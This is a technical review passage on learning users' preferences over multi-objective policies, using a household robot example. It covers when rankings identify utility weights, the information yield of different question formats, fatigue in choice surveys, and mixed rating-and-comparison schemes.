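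Cao and colleagues' theorem generalises this. For any algorithm that learns preferences only from rankings of objectives, some users' regret (the total utility lost compared with always making the best choice) grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Collecting more rankings doesn't help, because the missing constant never affects how users rank the objectives.

The theorem is stated for any two undominated options with different scores, but the argument works only if their total scores differ. A's scores add up to 1.1 and B's to 1.3, so adding 2 to each weight raises B's utility by 0.4 more than A's. Two policies with scores of (0.9, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6) have the same total, so adding the same constant to each weight never changes which one is better.

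#### Does the result depend on the exponential?

The result holds under some other response models but not all. In a probit model, the ranking depends on the difference between the weights plus a random error. Weights of (1, 0) and (3, 2) have the same difference, so rankings still cannot distinguish them. The same is true if users never make mistakes, because both owners then put speed first every time.

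The problem disappears if each objective's strength is its weight rather than the exponential of its weight:

P(speed first) = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

The first owner now puts speed first every time, and the second does so 60% of the time. Multiplying the weights by a constant is the only change that leaves the probabilities the same, and it never changes the best policy. Unlimited rankings would therefore determine w up to that constant.

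The rankings alone can't determine which version is right. If an owner puts speed first 73% of the time, the exponential version with weights 1 apart and the other version with w = 0.73 both fit the data perfectly.

Requiring the weights to sum to one leaves (1, 0) as the only exponential solution, provided it is known how reliably the owner ranks objectives. If the weights are instead multiplied by an unknown reliability β before taking exponentials, w = 1 with β = 1 and w = 0.6 with β = 5 both give 73%.

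Cao and colleagues instead combine rankings with a utility score that the user reports after each choice. The rankings determine the differences between the weights, and the scores determine the missing constant. For example, if the owner reports a utility of 3.3 for B, the weights must be (3, 2). Regret then grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of decisions. In simulations based on hotel and beer reviews, the combined method had lower regret than the alternatives, including one that learned from scores alone.

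Real users may find it difficult to report utility on a consistent scale. In the robot example, an easier remedy is to ask each owner to compare A and B once, because their answers would differ.

### Average returns and individual outcomes

With a non-linear utility, a policy's value also depends on whether the user cares about its average results or about each result separately. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish two criteria, where G is the list of returns from one run:

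- the utility of average returns, u(E[G])
- the average utility of returns, E[u(G)].

The two are equal for a weighted sum but differ for the owner who judges by the weaker score. Suppose B and C each earn the same scores every day, and we compare running B daily with mixing it four to one with C, as before.

| Policy | Average scores | Utility of average returns | Average utility of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
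| B every day | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B and C mixed | (0.64, 0.64) | 0.64 | 0.56 |

An owner who cares about long-run averages should choose the mixture, while one who cares about each day should choose B. As *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) notes, users with the same non-linear utility function can prefer different policies for this reason.

A question that shows only average scores can't distinguish these owners. Both see (0.7, 0.6) and (0.64, 0.64) and pick the second, because the question doesn't show that the scores vary from day to day. A question that describes the individual days would distinguish the owners.

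Mertens and colleagues suggest that average returns suit a company that processes thousands of videos a day, whereas a patient who will have a treatment once cares about the individual outcome. Some problems involve both. In their example, a high dose of a toxic substance can harm a worker within a day, while low doses cause harm over months. The robot's owner might care about a flat battery on any one evening and about the monthly electricity bill. Mertens and colleagues argue that current methods handle only one timescale at a time, so a system would first have to find out which ones matter to the user.

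#### Asking about gambles

Choices between gambles can reveal the shape of a utility function. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) uses questions that offer a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble between two others. For example, the robot's owner could choose between a guaranteed energy score of 0.6 and a gamble that gives 0.9 with probability q and 0.3 otherwise.

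The system changes q until the owner finds the options equally good. An owner with linear utility would stop at q = 0.5. An owner who has no use for energy savings above 0.6 would accept the gamble only at q = 1. Setting u(0.3) to 0 and u(0.9) to 1 makes u(0.6) equal to the final q. Repeating this with other scores determines the whole utility curve, except for its zero point and unit.

This assumes that the user maximises expected utility, and the paper acknowledges that people's answers can violate that theory. The owner might dislike gambling itself, and the system would then wrongly infer that their utility for energy savings is curved.

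Even error-free comparisons of single runs can't replace such questions, because they don't show how much better a good run is than a mediocre one. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a variable policy.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result for language models. Comparisons of answers to individual prompts can't always identify the best model, because they don't reveal which prompts matter most. A user may prefer one model on two prompts for its better style, and another on a third prompt because it removes a dangerous medical error. The theorem doesn't apply when a user compares whole policies and knows how each one behaves, because the user can then pick the best policy from their order alone.

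### Learning the order or the strength as well

Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, distinguish learning the order of the options from learning the order of the differences between them. For ten options, they count 45 questions for the first and 4,950 for the second. The larger number includes reversed pairs and comparisons of an option with itself. Comparing just the 45 preferences with one another would take 990 questions, which is still far too many.

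Two shortcuts use only questions about pairs of options. In the first, the system infers strength of preference from response times. A stricter version assumes that the reciprocals of the times add up, so the system can calculate some times instead of measuring them. If the owner takes 4 seconds to choose B over C and 4 seconds to choose C over A, then choosing B over A should take 2 seconds, since 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Few people's response times are likely to follow this rule so regularly.

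In the second shortcut, the user labels the strength of each preference, for instance as slight or clear. The user then relabels the slight preferences relative to one another, does the same for the clear ones, and continues until all the differences are in order. Two labels are enough if the user applies them consistently.

For the robot's owner, B's lead over C equals C's lead over A. If the owner could report this exactly, the report would fix w at 0.5, but the owner's ranking of the policies is already enough to choose B. Jansen and colleagues show more generally that, under certain conditions, a system can find the best choice without learning all of a user's preferences.

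### When the gaps matter

If the owner only wants the best of the four existing policies, a correct ranking is enough for any utility function, linear or not. B ranks first and stays first under any increasing transformation of the utility.

New policies can reopen the choice, as the software update did in the first section. A policy with scores of (0.8, 0.5), for example, would beat B when w is above 0.5, which the ranking leaves possible. But keeping B would reduce utility by only 0.009 at most, compared with 0.033 if the system had learned only that w was between 0.4 and 0.667.

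These limits hold only if utility is linear. Without that assumption, the old ranking cannot determine whether the new policy is better than B, because neither policy dominates the other. Old answers extend to new policies only through the linear assumption, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed until a new policy is introduced.

Pukdee and colleagues found signs of the same problem in language-model data. They trained reward models on four datasets and tested them all on comparisons like those in one of the four. Models trained on the two datasets that covered the relevant differences least well were the least accurate, at 74 to 75%. Models trained on the other two reached 78% and 82%, and the 82% came from training on the dataset that matched the test.

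When an objective is added, the earlier answers may not constrain its weight at all. If all the policies in the earlier questions were equally noisy, for example, the answers fit any weight on quietness. They may still determine how the owner trades speed for energy saving, but the system has to ask new questions before it can judge a slower, quieter policy.

A change in the environment can also make a learned reward unreliable. Suppose a delivery route is dry half the time and wet half the time, and a system learns only the average reward for taking it. Very different rewards for dry and wet roads could produce the same average, so if the road is then always wet, the system cannot tell from the average how good the route is. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of data, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the effects of actions have changed. A system that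 learns only weights on measured objectives is less affected, because it can measure each policy's speed and energy use again on wet roads and apply the same weights.

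## What each format yields per question and per minute, and how it tires people

If a question has n possible answers and the user never makes a mistake, one answer carries at most log₂ n bits. It carries that much only if all n answers were equally likely beforehand.

| Format | Possible answers | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison with "about equal" | 3 | 1.58 |
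| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.39 |
| Ranking of four policies | 24 | 4.58 |

By this count, one ranking of four policies is worth more than four comparisons. In practice the gap is much smaller, because some answers are impossible or unlikely, people make mistakes, and they can answer fewer questions when each one takes longer.

### Rankings that no weights produce

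With linear utility, only seven of the 24 rankings of the robot's policies are consistent with any weight w, so a ranking gives at most log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits about w. If all weights are equally likely beforehand, the average is only 2.30 bits, because the seven rankings correspond to ranges of w with different widths. The two widest ranges each have a probability of one third, and the narrowest has 3%.

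Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give a general formula for the number of possible rankings. They place each option at a point in a d-dimensional space and assume that a user prefers options closer to some ideal point. Write R(n, d) for the number of possible rankings of n options. It is 1 if there is only one option or if d is zero, and adding the nth option raises it by

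(n − 1) × R(n − 1, d − 1).

The same count works for linear utility if d is the number of free weights, which is one less than the number of objectives. The robot has one free weight. Its first three policies allow four rankings, and the fourth adds three cuts to the line of weights, which makes seven rankings.

| Policies | All orders | Possible with two objectives | Possible with three objectives |
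|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 (4.6 bits) | 7 (2.8 bits) | 18 (4.2 bits) |
| 10 | 3,628,800 (21.8 bits) | 46 (5.5 bits) | 916 (9.8 bits) |

These are upper limits, because some cuts may fall where a weight would be negative. Long rankings lose the most. Sorting ten policies with two objectives takes a lot of work and yields at most 5.5 bits, which six well-chosen comparisons could also supply. The formula allows every order when there are at least as many objectives as policies.

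### Skipping questions with known answers

Because so few rankings are possible, a system can infer the results of many comparisons without asking the user. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the options in random order and compares each new one with those before it. It asks the user only when earlier answers don't already determine the result.

Suppose the robot's policies come up in the order A, D, C, B. The owner prefers A to D, so w is above 0.484, and then prefers C to A, so w is below 0.545. Those two answers settle the other four comparisons and give the full ranking B, C, A, D. The system can choose B without showing it to the owner, although this relies entirely on utility being linear. In the order A, B, C, D, the algorithm needs four questions.

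Jamieson and Nowak prove that the average number of questions grows only in proportion to d log n. In simulations with 100 options, it never exceeded twice the theoretical minimum. Choosing pairs at random is far less efficient and may require almost every pair to determine the ranking. For the robot's owner, three random pairs out of the six have a 20% chance of including the two that matter, and five have a 67% chance.

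### What errors and poor questions cost

If a question splits the possibilities in half, its answer carries 1 bit when answers are always right, 0.53 bits when 10% are wrong, and 0.19 bits when 25% are wrong. A system can repeat questions and take the majority answer, but in Jamieson and Nowak's guarantee the number of repetitions grows with 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the error rate. This factor is 1.6 when p is 10%, 4 at 25%, and 25 at 40%.

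Repeating a question also fails if a person gives the same wrong answer each time. For this case, they propose asking about options that probably lie between the two being compared. To check whether the owner prefers B to D, for example, the system could ask about B and C, then C and D. They tested this on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were, after placing the sounds on a two-dimensional map. The algorithm used 14.5% of the possible comparisons, and its results differed from people's judgments on 31% of pairs. The map, fitted to all the similarity judgments, differed on 23%.

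Finer answers lose a larger share of their bits to error. If every true position is equally likely beforehand, a slider answer carries 4.39 bits without error, but at most 0.92 bits with the placement error that Wilde and colleagues estimated for their slider. A plain choice with the same error would carry 0.55 bits, so the slider's advantage falls from more than four times as many bits to at most 1.7 times as many.

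The choice of question can matter more than the format. With β at 20 and all weights equally likely, "A or D?" yields 0.85 bits and "A or B?" yields 0.54, while comparing B with its near twin yields almost nothing. Ratings also vary widely. If the owner makes no mistakes and the system knows their 1-to-9 scale, rating A yields 2.57 bits because A's utility depends strongly on w. Rating B yields only 0.54 because nearly every owner would give it a 6.

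### From questions to seconds

In the job-offer study by Zintgraf and colleagues, a pairwise answer took about 4 seconds and a ranking or grouping answer took 6 to 7.5 seconds. A ranking or grouping answer therefore had to provide 1.5 to 1.9 times as much information as a pairwise answer to yield the same amount per minute.

The ratio depends on the person and the task. It was 1.2 for one of the two traffic experts in Amsterdam and 4.0 for the other, although the order in which they used the formats affected their times. Chen and colleagues set it at 4 for a full ranking in the revised effort units they used in their simulations.

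The robot example shows that the better format can depend on whether information is measured per question or per minute. Suppose the policies arrive in the order A, B, C, D, all weights are equally likely, and the owner makes no mistakes. Three rounds of ranking then yield 2.30 bits, compared with 1.83 bits from three comparisons that keep the winner each time. In the last column of the table, the system chooses the pairs freely and gets the full ranking in at most three comparisons. The times come from the job study.

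| Bits gained | Ranking | Comparisons, keeping the winner | Comparisons, best pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per question | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Per policy inspected | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Per minute | 6.1 to 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.7 |

Ranking yields more information than the winner-keeping scheme per question and per policy, but less per minute. It yields 1.26 times as much per question, but would need 1.5 times as much to match the scheme per minute. When the system can pick any pair to compare, ranking has no advantage on any of the three measures. This result depends on having only one free weight and four policies. With more objectives, fewer answers can be inferred from earlier ones, so a ranking can provide more new information.

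The per-minute figures also assume that users can take in a policy as quickly as a job offer with three attributes, but judging a robot's behaviour may mean watching a video. If each new policy takes an extra 60 seconds to watch, a comparison takes 64 seconds and a ranking step takes 66 to 67.5. Ranking then breaks even if it yields just 3 to 5% more information. In the robot example, ranking overtakes the winner-keeping scheme once watching each policy takes about 4 to 9 seconds. It is therefore better to compare formats by the number of policies inspected when looking takes longer than answering, and by seconds when users can read the options at a glance.

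### Fatigue over a session

Designers of a system that asks 40 questions need to know whether the last ten answers are as reliable as the first ten. If a user's error rate rose from 10% to 20% by the end, a question with two equally likely answers would yield 0.28 bits instead of 0.53, about half as much information.

Studies that ask people to compare policies rarely run long enough to measure fatigue. The best evidence comes from choice experiments in transport, health and environmental economics. In these surveys, people repeatedly choose between options described by a few attributes, such as travel time and cost. Each choice resembles comparing the value vectors of two or three policies.

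#### Consistency

Many researchers keep such surveys short because of a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which people's choices became less consistent as they answered up to 16 questions. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, checked whether this holds more widely, using five transport surveys from four countries with 8 to 16 questions per person. For each question number they estimated a scale factor, which plays the same role as β in the Bradley-Terry model. A falling scale means answers depend less on the attributes and more on chance.

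None of the surveys showed a clear downward trend, and a few showed signs of improvement. Each person saw the questions in a random order, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results. Many earlier studies may not have randomized the order.

The first answer was sometimes the least informative. Among Danish non-commuters, so many people chose the left-hand option in the first question that travel time had no significant effect on their choices. This habit faded quickly. Starting with one practice question, or varying which policy appears on the left, would reduce its effect.

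People's weights also shifted in some surveys. In a 15-question study of rail travel, sensitivity to time, cost and safety grew by different amounts. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may discover their true preferences as they answer. This is a different problem from fatigue. If the robot's owner starts with a weight of 0.35 and settles on 0.5, a system that gives all answers equal influence will estimate something in between.

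The evidence from longer surveys is less reassuring. Hess and colleagues' review includes an experiment with 96 questions in which consistency rose at first and then fell. Another study found that people learned over the first nine questions and tired afterwards. In a third, people answered 5, 9, 13 or 17 questions. Those with nine were more consistent than those with five, while those with 17 were slightly less so.

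Averages can also hide the people who tire. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, asked people in Ireland about protecting rare fish. Their model allowed preferences and consistency to change between the early, middle and late questions, in a pattern that could vary from person to person. About two-thirds of people were stable throughout. Most of the others seemed to learn early and tire towards the end, so their answers in the middle best reflected what they wanted.

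#### Speed

People answer much faster after the first question. *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states* reports response times for 13 questions about trading length of life against health. Across eight versions of the survey, the median time ranged from 72 to 120 seconds for the first question, 13 to 21 for the second and 10 to 15 for the last.

In *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods* (Brown, Kingsley and colleagues, 2008), people became faster and more consistent over a long random series of paired choices. This suggests that they sped up because of practice, not carelessness.

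This pattern makes it hard to extrapolate from one-minute tests. People may spend much of the minute learning the display, so a format that takes longer to learn would look worse than it would after ten minutes. But a minute is too short for anyone to get tired.

#### Dropout

Some people stop before the end of a survey. *Valuing SF-6Dv2 Using a Discrete Choice Experiment in a General Population* assigned choice questions about health to 1,979 people in Quebec, and 39% did not finish. Those who stopped were older and less educated on average, and more likely to be retired or to live alone. The choice questions took about eight minutes on average. *Estimating a Preference-Based Value Set for the Mental Health Quality of Life* reports that 17.7% dropped out of a Dutch survey, which took a median of 15 minutes in total.

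Neither figure shows at which question people left, so neither can be used to set a safe number of questions. If tired people leave, those who remain will also look more consistent than the whole group would have. Someone choosing a policy for their own robot may have more reason to finish than a survey respondent, but may also accept the first tolerable policy to get the questions over with.

#### Formats without long tests

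All of this evidence concerns choices between two or more options. There is no comparable evidence of how answers change over a long session for full rankings, groupings, sliders or ratings of policies. The slowest ranking session in Amsterdam lasted just over six minutes. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, people gave 100 ratings per task and reported a low workload, but an overall workload score can't show whether the hundredth rating was as careful as the first.

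Best-worst questions, in which people name the best and worst of several items, come closest to rankings, but *Valuing informal carers’ quality of life using best-worst scaling* tested for fatigue only by comparing the first four questions with the last four. A ranking that grows with every round could tire people sooner than a series of separate choices, because each new policy joins a longer list, or it could tire them less, because they already know most of the list. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

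### Mixing ratings and comparisons

A system can combine formats, using quick ratings to identify poor policies and then comparisons to distinguish between the good ones. Two papers from 2026 test this idea with simulated users.

#### Ratings first, comparisons second

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is the user's dividing line between good and bad. The model learns this score along with the others. Ratings and comparisons then both fit into one extended Bradley-Terry model.

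The model provably always has a single best estimate. Raising an item's rating never lowers its estimated score relative to the dividing line, and strengthening a comparison in an item's favour never lowers its estimated score relative to the other item. If the possible answers are bounded, changing one answer can shift the estimates by only a limited amount.

The system divides a fixed budget between the formats in advance. It first collects ratings of randomly chosen items and uses those ratings to estimate every item's score. It spends the rest of the budget on comparisons, picking each pair with a probability proportional to exp(score 1 + score 2), so that items with high estimated scores appear in the most comparisons.

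In a simple simulation with 100 items, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture of ratings and comparisons. The simulation treated the two formats as equally demanding, chose all questions at random, and gave every item's score equal importance.

The mixture did best when the researchers changed these conditions so that a comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items were far better than the rest, and errors about top items counted much more. In one version, where the system was also given each item's membership in one of five groups, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget did about equally well.

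That version had a budget of 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item, which no single user could supply. The simulation also treated repeated ratings of the same item as independent. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for one person, who would probably remember the previous rating.

#### Choosing the format at every step

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, let the system decide after each answer whether to ask for another thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating or for a comparison. The aim is to select the best k items, where k can be one. Each decision follows the same steps:

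1. The system sets a quality threshold that it expects k items to exceed.
2. It estimates how far the items it would currently select might fall below the threshold, and how far the others might rise above it. The total is the expected loss.
3. For every possible rating and comparison, it calculates how much the answer should reduce this loss, and divides the reduction by the cost of the question.
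4. It asks the question with the highest result.

The system focuses most on items near the threshold and items of uncertain quality. Near the end of the budget, it switches to a rule that assigns value only to answers that could change the selection immediately.

A simpler measure of uncertainty would favour ratings too much, because ratings show how good the items are on average, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. Goldberger and Rudi avoid this by letting the threshold move with the items, so that learning the average doesn't count. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the expected loss from choosing the wrong items approaches zero as the budget grows.

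The simulations covered between 10 and 160 items, with a budget equal to four ratings per item. Ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, but a comparison used as much of the budget as two or three ratings. The system mostly requested ratings in the first half, then moved towards comparisons between items close to the cut-off.

Ratings alone led to losses 1.3 to 16 times as large as those from the mixture of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each comparison counted as two ratings. When each counted as three, losses grew by 57 to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43 to 88% with the mixture.

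A rough calculation shows why the time each format takes matters. If every question splits the possibilities evenly, a comparison answered correctly 85% of the time carries 0.39 bits, and a rating answered correctly 75% of the time carries 0.19. One comparison is then worth about two ratings, so if it takes twice as long as a rating, the two formats yield about the same information per minute. If it takes three times as long, ratings provide rough information faster.

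The flexible system also had smaller losses than a fixed schedule that split the budget evenly between ratings and comparisons. The losses were smaller in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, and the two exceptions could have been due to chance. For a small problem, the fixed schedule may be good enough. The flexible system also needs reasonable estimates of how accurate people are. When simulated people were much more accurate than estimated, its losses were 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than with the correct estimate.

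#### Are ratings really cheaper?

Both papers depend on ratings being quicker to give than comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi cite earlier research for this, but Shah and colleagues' crowd workers took longer on scoring tasks than on comparison tasks. The type of rating may explain the difference, since a thumbs-up takes one click, whereas estimating a distance or choosing a number takes thought. If a rating takes as long as a comparison, mixing the two loses its main advantage.

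Policies also differ from the items in most of these simulations, where each item's quality was a separate unknown. With linear utility, one answer about A and D gives information about every policy on the Pareto front, so a system can find the promising policies without rating them all. Fageot and colleagues' model can represent this if it uses value vectors as the items' known features, but they tested it only with simple groups. A mixture is more likely to help when utility has no simple form and there are many policies to screen.
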